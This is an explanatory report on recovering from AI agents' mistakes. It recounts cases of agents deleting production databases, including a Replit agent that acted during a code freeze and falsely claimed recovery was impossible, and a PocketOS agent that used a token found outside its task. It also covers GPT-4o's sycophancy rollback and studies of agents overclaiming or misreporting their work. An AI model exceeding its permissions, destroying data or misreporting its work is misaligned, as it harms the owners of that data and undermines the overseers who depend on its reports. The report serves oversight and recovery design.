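DualLane's error rate is the most useful of these figures for planning recovery because it measures an agent's mistakes in real use. Its designers had already tried to limit such mistakes by giving the agent tested plans for common tasks. But the rate alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers that engineers ignored from changes that damaged a service, so a company can't use it to predict how many rollbacks to expect. It also shouldn't be subtracted from the 96.5%, which comes from a different test.

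The companies that built these agents also produced the figures, and Balasubramanian found no independent replication or shared benchmark. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failed trials. His review also relied on the papers' abstracts, which leave out many details about how the companies counted errors.

The same caution applies to products on sale. Mohamed Kadri reports in *Who Operates the Operators?* that the monitoring company Datadog released an agent called Bits AI SRE in December 2025. Datadog says the agent can find the cause of a problem before an engineer logs in. In a demonstration by AWS, its DevOps Agent took four minutes to trace errors to a recent release. Both examples end with a diagnosis, which would have helped Cloudflare but would not by itself have restored the file.

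### Withdrawing a model

A company can also roll back the AI model itself. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

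OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before the full release, much as an operator tests a change on a few servers. Those users seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway. The staged release failed because the fault improved the results on its main measures. People often enjoy flattery, so their approval couldn't show that the model was agreeing with them too much.

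The rollback sent new conversations to the old model, but it didn't change what people had read over the previous four days. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. If somebody had left a job or ended a friendship after the model praised the idea, restoring the old version couldn't reverse that. The flattering replies also stayed in users' saved conversations, and if a user continued one of those conversations, the restored model would receive the replies as context.

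A faulty model that acts through tools would also leave changes in other systems. To find them all, a company would need an action history that records which model version took each action.

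## Incidents in which AI agents deleted live data

Since mid-2025, several people have publicly described how an AI agent deleted their production data, the data that a working service needs, as opposed to the copies that developers use for tests. In most of the well-documented cases, the owner recovered most or all of the data, but often from a copy they had not made themselves. Two owners initially had good reason to think that no recent copy existed.

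### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with it and had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. The agent deleted his production database anyway. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

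According to LatestLY, the agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not work for databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. He suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or didn't know what recovery options it had, Fortune (2025) reports. The answer was dangerous either way, because an owner who believes it may start rebuilding without looking for the surviving copy.

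Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had been able to delete production data. Within days the company began giving projects separate databases for development and production. Masad said Replit already had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project, according to The Stack.

### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an incident in which Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, wanted to move a second website to AWS and run both sites on the same cloud resources. Claude Code, the programming agent he used, advised against sharing the resources, but he didn't want to pay for two setups.

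Grigorev managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole setup of servers, networks and databases. Terraform relies on a state file, which lists everything that currently exists. The deletion happened in four steps:

1. Grigorev had the agent run Terraform without the state file, so Terraform created duplicates of resources that already existed.
2. He stopped the work halfway and asked the agent to identify the duplicates.
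3. He uploaded the missing state file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates first.
4. The agent followed the state file instead and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, intending to build everything again correctly.

The state file also described DataTalks.Club, so the command removed both websites. It also deleted a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots that Grigorev relied on as backups. AWS support helped him restore the data within about a day.

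The command was so destructive because the state file was accurate. A tool can use a complete list of a company's resources to delete them as well as to rebuild them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single call, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its database ran on Railway, a cloud provider.

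The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. It found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token that the agent had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed deleting production volumes.

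#### What PocketOS recovered

Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same call deleted them too. The newest copy he could find was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

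Several reports rely on this account. Techzine, for example, says that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. But Crane wrote his post before Railway had finished recovering the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it, and he later said that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Cooper told Leib the same. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, also reports that the customer has all its data again. Crane's confirmation settles the question, because he had strongly criticised Railway the day before and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success.

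Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. It makes them even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's call also deleted the entries for PocketOS's backups, which made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway doesn't specify which copy it restored, but at least one that Crane could not see had survived.

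The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane made contact. The recovery on Sunday came about two days after the deletion on Friday afternoon, so PocketOS spent most of that time waiting for somebody who knew about the surviving copies and could restore them.

Meanwhile, PocketOS had started using the three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the database, although Stripe was still billing them. Restoring Friday's database would bring those accounts back but leave out any bookings made since. Somebody would therefore have had to combine the restored records with the newer ones, the same problem that arises whenever people keep working after a mistake.

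#### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but neither stopped the deletion. He argued that instructions to a model are only advice, so the services it can reach must enforce the limits. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because it deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, kept backups with the original and issued tokens that allowed any action.

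Railway replied that the request carried a valid token and that its software handled it like any other. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given full permissions. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane was wrong that Railway had no restricted tokens, but the restrictions Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token restricted to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume, even if Crane needed it only for domains. But PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that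 deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who was rebuilding part of a personal website with Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to read the code, run commands, and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

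The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of that structure and needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and then rebuilds from a folder of saved changes. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied that database.

This reset all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users and reviews. The folder of saved changes used to rebuild the database was also out of date, so two tables missing from it disappeared entirely.

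The agent detected the damage within minutes, stopped and reported to the developer that it was at fault. Most of the information could be restored from backups and data stored elsewhere, but the developer had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. The only source for this case is one person's post, so the details are less certain than those of the PocketOS case, in which the customer and the supplier confirmed each other's accounts.

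An agent can also delete live data while trying to undo its own error. Opus 5 did this when it mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### Two cases in which the agent's role is disputed

#### The AWS outage and Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming agent, make changes that caused an outage the previous December. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to "delete and re-create" an environment. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours and affected a service in one of AWS's two regions in China, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage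 Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

Amazon published a correction saying that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any other tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

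These accounts are mostly compatible, because the newspaper's sources described what the agent did and Amazon explained why the permissions allowed it. The PocketOS deletion also combined an agent's bad decision with excessive permissions. Both accounts describe an interrupted service rather than a loss of customers' data, so the outage provides little evidence about data recovery.

#### A Swedish television series, October 2026

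The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted a complete, edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the deletion destroyed several hundred days of work. Tom's Hardware covered the story in English in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

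The broadcaster, TV4, changed its explanation during the day. It first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about any involvement of AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an "independently acting" AI agent and that the main problem was a failed backup. Later that afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

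Lindqvist's wording could mean that a person deleted the files with the help of an AI tool, but TV4's final statement rules that out. Only anonymous sources contradict that statement, so this is not an established case of deletion by an agent.

Nobody disputes that the edit was lost. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the original footage survived, but Mastiff had no working copy of the edit. TV4 therefore had to postpone the premiere from 22 November to 2027 while the editors redid their work.

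### What decided whether the data came back

| Case | Task | Access | What was lost | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an application, during a freeze | The live database | The production database | Earlier versions held by Replit | Lemkin recovered the data; time unclear |
| Kiro (disputed) | Changes to an AWS service | A role with excessive permissions | Reportedly the service's environment | Unclear | Service back after a reported 13 hours |
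| DataTalks.Club | Moving a second website | Control of the whole cloud setup | Two websites, a database and its snapshots | Data that AWS support could restore | About a day |
| PocketOS | Routine work on a test system | A token for the whole account | A volume and access to its backups | Copies held by Railway | All data, after about two days |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rebuilding web pages | The live database | The contents of 22 tables | Backups and data stored elsewhere | Most data; time unclear |
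| Television edit (disputed) | Unclear | Reportedly the production server | A finished season | The original footage | Months of new editing |

The clearest difference between these incidents is whether a recent copy existed outside the agent's reach. A copy is out of reach if no credential the agent can find can delete it, and if deleting the original doesn't delete it too. Grigorev's snapshots failed the second condition because they disappeared with the database. A company can meet both conditions by keeping backups in a separate account with its own login and never storing that login on a machine where the agent works.

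Grigorev and Crane both relied on their supplier for the copy that saved them, which is risky. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an AI agent was involved. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request* (shkumbin), Railway's support bot told a customer that the company doesn't restore data deleted by users. That customer had waited several months, so the copies may have expired anyway. Still, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and a customer who attracts less attention can't assume that a chief executive will step in.

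How much a company can recover also depends on the age of its copies. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily copies (kept for six days), weekly copies (27 days) and monthly copies (89 days). A company that uses only the daily schedule can lose up to a day's work when it restores the latest copy. If an agent damages records and nobody notices for a week, all of that company's remaining copies will contain the damage.

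Separate environments help only if their credentials are separate too. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the token it found worked everywhere. The agent later wrote that it had assumed its deletion would affect only staging. In the Opus 5 case, the agent could have emptied a test database without harm if that database had its own password and the agent didn't also have the password for the live one.

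Mastiff had a backup system, but it failed, and the company apparently discovered this only when it needed the copy. The usual way to find such a fault earlier is to restore a backup regularly and check the result. Grigorev began doing this periodically after his own data loss. He also moved the state file off his computer, added protection against deletion in Terraform and AWS, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

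### Why these cases can't be turned into a rate

Nobody knows how many live databases AI agents work on or how often they delete one by mistake. The known cases became public mainly because the owner wrote about them and many people found the story interesting. A developer who quickly restores a table from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, while a company that permanently loses its customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet. These omissions bias the recovery rate among known cases in opposite directions, so that rate isn't a reliable estimate for all cases.

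Incident databases don't solve this problem, because their entries often rely on the first news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention that Railway restored the data. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), its entry on the DataTalks.Club case, also leaves out the recovery. Anyone counting losses from these summaries would record two lasting losses, although both owners got their data back.

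The cases are better evidence of how failures happen, because a single confirmed example is enough to show that one call can delete a volume and hide its backups, or that an agent can wrongly declare a database unrecoverable.

### What vendors changed

Railway made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours. Its web dashboard already allowed this, so Crane could have undone the deletion himself if he had deleted the volume there by hand. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups so that they no longer disappear at the same time as the volume.

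Delayed deletion works well when somebody notices the mistake quickly. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been enough. But 48 hours would be too short if an agent deleted a little-used volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. The delay also protects nothing if the agent can cancel it, so permanently deleting data should require a separate credential.

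Undoing a deletion may not restore everything a service needs. InfluxData, which makes database software, lets customers recover a deleted database within a grace period they can set. According to *Undelete a database*, the data come back with the old limits and retention period, but any access tokens deleted with the database do not. The owner has to create new tokens, and programs that relied on the old ones can't connect until somebody updates those programs to use the new tokens.

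Railway now also directs agents to a connection with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens, and access only to the projects the user selects. Its own agent holds back destructive changes until the user reviews them, a form of staging. These limits apply only to agents that use the approved route. The PocketOS agent bypassed the usual protections with an old token it found on the computer, and another agent could do the same wherever such a token remains.

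Replit separated its development and production databases, which addresses the cause of Lemkin's loss more directly than better rollback would. It also improved its rollback and added a planning-only mode for its agent. Prisma similarly removed dangerous functions. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that version 8 has no reset command or shadow database, so the mistake in the Opus 5 case could not recur in that form. But an agent with full access to a database can still delete tables with an ordinary database command.

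Several programming tools now save checkpoints as the agent works, but they differ in what they cover. Replit's restore includes a project's database, as Lemkin found. Claude Code's rewind function doesn't reverse shell commands, so it would not have restored the DataTalks.Club database or the tables that Prisma emptied.

Rubrik, which sells backup software, has a feature called Agent Rewind that links a record of an agent's actions to Rubrik's backup copies, so that an administrator can find what the agent changed and restore it. This link could shorten the search for the right copy. Agent Rewind can restore only data that Rubrik was already backing up, and a customer's booking made after the last copy would still be missing.

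## Whether action histories and undo lead to well-placed trust

A company that can see everything an agent did and reverse most of it can reasonably let the agent do more, but only if it judges both the agent and the recovery methods correctly. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review of how people use automated systems, calls trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little do work themselves that it would do better. Trust in an agent that changes things is well placed if people rely on the agent only as far as its performance and the chance of correcting its mistakes justify.

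Those are separate judgments. The cloud company could be right that its agent seldom deletes the wrong volume but wrong that it could recover a deleted one. Trust can also be warranted for one task or time and not another, and Lee and See discuss this as specificity. An agent may be good at choosing how many servers to run but bad at handling refunds, or it may perform well in a quiet month but badly at the end of a quarter.

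An action history can show how often the agent was wrong and how often a reversal worked, so it can inform both judgments if it is accurate and someone uses it.

### Evidence that nobody used

A record achieves little by itself. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error in time to correct it, but agents ignored that evidence in 60 of the 68 (88%). In 41 of those 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one run, an agent verifying a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

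In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the error typically began 18% of the way through and the failure typically came two-thirds of a run later, so there was usually time to act. Nobody has tested an independent judge on these runs, but the study estimates that one reading the overlooked evidence could have caught the error in 70 of them, compared with the 35 in which restoring the agent's own state would have been enough.

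The AI annotator was Anthropic's Claude. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how often human annotators would agree with it, but they compared its answers with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 52 of these (59%). Some disagreement is natural because the people had marked the decisive mistake, while Claude looked for the earliest one. Even so, the percentages are rough estimates.

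One finding comes from a text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. In 26 of 58 runs by one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent, usually the one browsing the web, for 21 of these 25 failures. An owner who relied on their labels would lose trust in the wrong component.

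### Agents' accounts of their own work

Most owners don't read the full record but rely on the agent's summary, which is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and explain how much they had covered. The files fit within every model's context window. Software checked the tool calls and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

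Over 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents missed at least one file in 774 (67.9%):

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs |
|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 |
| It had not read everything | 152 |

The first two groups, labeled misleading in the study, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Suppose the cloud company asks an agent to check 300 storage volumes before a deletion. If the agent checks only 280 but reports that none of the 300 is in use, the company has no reason to check the other 20.

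Reports from ordinary work have the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

These claims often accompanied real work. One agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The previous version had passed the health check, but the new one hadn't started. A company that believed this report might delete the checkpoint it still needed. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A third agent passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

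Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine of the final reports on these two kinds of task, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as 13%. A statement that recovery is impossible also needs a separate check, because Replit's agent made that claim and was wrong.

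### What an auditable history needs

Given these results, an agent's summary can't serve as the action history. The software that passes requests to the tools, or the services themselves, should write each entry when the action happens. Besides the details needed to reverse a change, an entry should identify the component that produced the result and, for a check, the exact version it tested. With those two details, an investigator could have traced the final answers that no agent wrote and the health check that belonged to an older version.

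A common way to protect the history against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. If eᵢ is entry i, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. For the cloud company, this would work as follows:

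1. When the agent refunds $200, the recording software writes entry 42 and computes h₄₂ from that entry and h₄₁.
2. Every few minutes, it copies the latest fingerprint to an account that the agent can't reach.
3. An auditor later recomputes the whole chain. If somebody has changed the refund in entry 42 to $20, h₄₂ and every later fingerprint come out differently and no longer match the copies.

Without the copies, an agent with full access to the log could change the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. A hash chain also can't reveal actions that nobody logged. To find those, the company has to compare its history with the records of the services involved, such as Stripe's list of refunds.

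Finally, the history must link each approval to its effects. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized them. For the refund, the history would link the manager's original task, the agent's proposal, the approval, Stripe's reference for the refund, and any later charge that reversed it. An auditor could then search for refunds without an approval, or for one approval that led to two refunds.

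The history should also include what the manager saw when approving the refund. Suppose the manager approved it because the agent wrote that the customer had agreed to a smaller service. The manager seems careless if the history shows only the approval. If it also includes the agent's statement and shows that no message from the customer supported it, the company knows which part of the process to fix.

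Software can do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the record of the work and uses a list of common kinds of misreporting. They tested it on 2,356 claims against the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with only a general request to find unfaithful claims:

| Method | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
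| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| General request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

Both methods had the same records, so the improvement came from how the model used them. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also raised some false alarms by being too strict, such as rejecting a claim that an installation had created a file because nobody had listed the folder's contents afterwards. Its checklist came from the same collection of programming conversations as the test reports, so FaithDetector may do worse on refunds or server changes.

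### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping and human control for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 12* covers logging, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Article 19 adds a duty for providers, the companies that supply a system.

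| Article | Main requirement for recovery and oversight |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |

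None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

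Article 12 requires less than recovery needs. The logs it requires must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it doesn't mention restoring anything, so a log could comply without recording a setting's earlier value. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and it doesn't require logs to be protected against alteration.

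The power to "reverse the output" is also limited. The Act defines outputs as things like predictions, recommendations and decisions, and reversing a decision doesn't remove its effects. If an AI system rejects a job applicant, a recruiter can reverse the rejection a week later, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job.

The six-month rule covers logs but not backups. Railway's longest backup schedule keeps copies for 89 days. A company that discovers after four months that an agent deleted a table could have a full record of the deletion but no copy of the data.

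Many agents that manage computer systems will probably fall outside these rules. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component, but under the 2026 regulation this doesn't include systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. An agent that cuts a cloud bill fits that description, even though it can delete a customer's data.

Under Article 14, the people in charge should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, because people can check an agent's work, feel sure of it and still miss a mistake.

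### Confident people who missed defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks the researchers provided in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

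Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They were almost as confident in their results in the other 43 tasks, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of them.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

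In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of them. Participants with more programming skill did better, but those who often used AI agents did not.

An undo button would have helped very little here. In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant never recognised that anything was wrong, and so had no reason to undo anything. Similarly, the cloud company's manager can restore the six servers with one command, but first has to learn that the customer needs them.

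Feedback may help people check work better without correcting their confidence. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Still, providing such feedback is a promising use for an action history, which could show a manager how last month's approvals turned out.

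The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The 28 out of 71 is therefore not a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes. The gap between confidence and results matters more, because it means a manager's feeling of having checked carefully enough is poor evidence that they have.

### Control and willingness to delegate

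An experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) suggests that people use a system more if they can change its output. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts, for example of students' scores on a mathematics test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They chose the model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and their results improved because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

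Participants who could adjust a forecast by only a couple of points were about as willing to use the model as those who could adjust it further. If undo has a similar effect, a button that restores only an agent's conversation could encourage as much delegation as one that restores the whole system, whether or not the recovery justifies it. However, participants adjusted forecasts before they counted, whereas undo comes after an action has taken effect. Greater use also helps only if the system is good at the task.

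In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 university students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students gave it a lot of freedom on low-risk tasks but wanted to approve actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Trust fell most sharply on a task that involved e-mail, not on a higher-stakes task, because the students could check the result of the higher-stakes one. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they considered the result a success.

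This pattern is sensible, since a sent e-mail is hard to recall. But the tasks also differed in stakes and privacy, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from reversibility. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary whether undo was available either, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of undo.

Such an experiment would give all participants the same agent and tasks, but only half of the participants would get a working undo function. It would measure how much people delegated, how carefully they checked, and how much damage remained at the end. The last measure is essential, because people with undo could check less and still end up with less damage. A third group, whose undo function sometimes restored only part of the system, would show whether people notice the function's limits.

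### Sensible delegation or careless approval

Supporters of undo, including GoEx's designers, argue that it makes letting an agent act first and judging the result afterwards reasonable. Undo also saves attention for the actions that need it. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a day, five of them irreversible, and a manager has 50 minutes to review them. The manager can spend 30 seconds on every change, or let the reversible ones through and spend ten minutes on each of the other five. In the study of 36 people, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may not be why they recognised it, but 30 seconds would rarely be enough to test a requirement properly.

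The objection is that people who expect to be able to undo mistakes will approve actions carelessly. Some indirect evidence supports this. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main study, regular AI users said they checked less when the stakes seemed low or the agent had done well so far. Undo could make the stakes seem lower than they are. But participants in the main study missed most silent defects even though nobody had offered them an undo function, so careless or badly aimed checking is common anyway. Nobody has measured how much undo adds to it.

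A small calculation shows when each side is right. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that somebody notices in time to undo it, and R the cost that remains after the undo. Suppose a mistake that nobody corrects costs $1,000, and that checking an action beforehand costs $10 and catches 40% of mistakes, about the share of silent defects that participants fixed. If the company relies on undo alone, the average cost per action is

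p × [d × R + (1 − d) × $1,000].

If it also checks first, only 60% of the mistakes get through, so the average cost is $10 plus 0.6 times that amount. The values in this table are invented, but they show how the best choice can change:

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (p) | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of noticing in time (d) | 90% | 30% |
| Cost left after undo (R) | $50 | $600 |
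| Average cost with undo only | $7.25 | $176.00 |
| Average cost with a check only | $40.00 | $130.00 |
| Average cost with both | $14.35 | $115.60 |

In familiar conditions, the manager is right to approve reversible actions without checking them, and checking would double the cost. Once conditions change, approving without checking becomes the most expensive choice. All three values can get worse at once, because an agent makes more mistakes in a situation it hasn't met, people don't know which symptoms to look for, and colleagues may have built on the agent's change before anyone tries to reverse it.

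The argument for delegation therefore depends on knowing which actions are still reversible. That is hard even in stable conditions, as the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels showed. The objection about careless approval is weakest when undo covers everything that matters and somebody would quickly notice a mistake, and much stronger when people have learned to rely on undo under conditions that have since changed.

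### When the old track record no longer applies

Suppose the cloud company's agent has made 200 changes without a mistake. If the next changes are of the same kind, the company can be 95% confident that the agent will get fewer than 1.5% of them wrong. That calculation no longer holds if the supplier replaces the model, the agent gets permission to issue refunds, or customers start their end-of-quarter accounts. The record of successful reversals can go out of date separately. If the company has moved a database since last restoring it, that restore is weak evidence that another would work.

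An action history can help here if each entry records the model version, the permissions and the system involved. The company can then count only the results from current conditions. Just after a model change, that count is zero, and the company should treat the agent as new regardless of the old total. This doesn't work for unrecorded changes, such as a customer's unusually busy week.

A visible mistake may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the result only suggests an effect. If the effect is real, a rollback will not keep a manager alert for more than a task or two, and a fixed rule would be safer, such as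 checking a set number of actions after every rollback or change of model.

How much trust those checks can justify depends on what share of mistakes they catch. If an agent makes 59 changes in a row and a check that catches every mistake finds none, the company can be 95% confident that the agent is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the check catches only 40% of mistakes, the same result is compatible with an error rate of about 12%.
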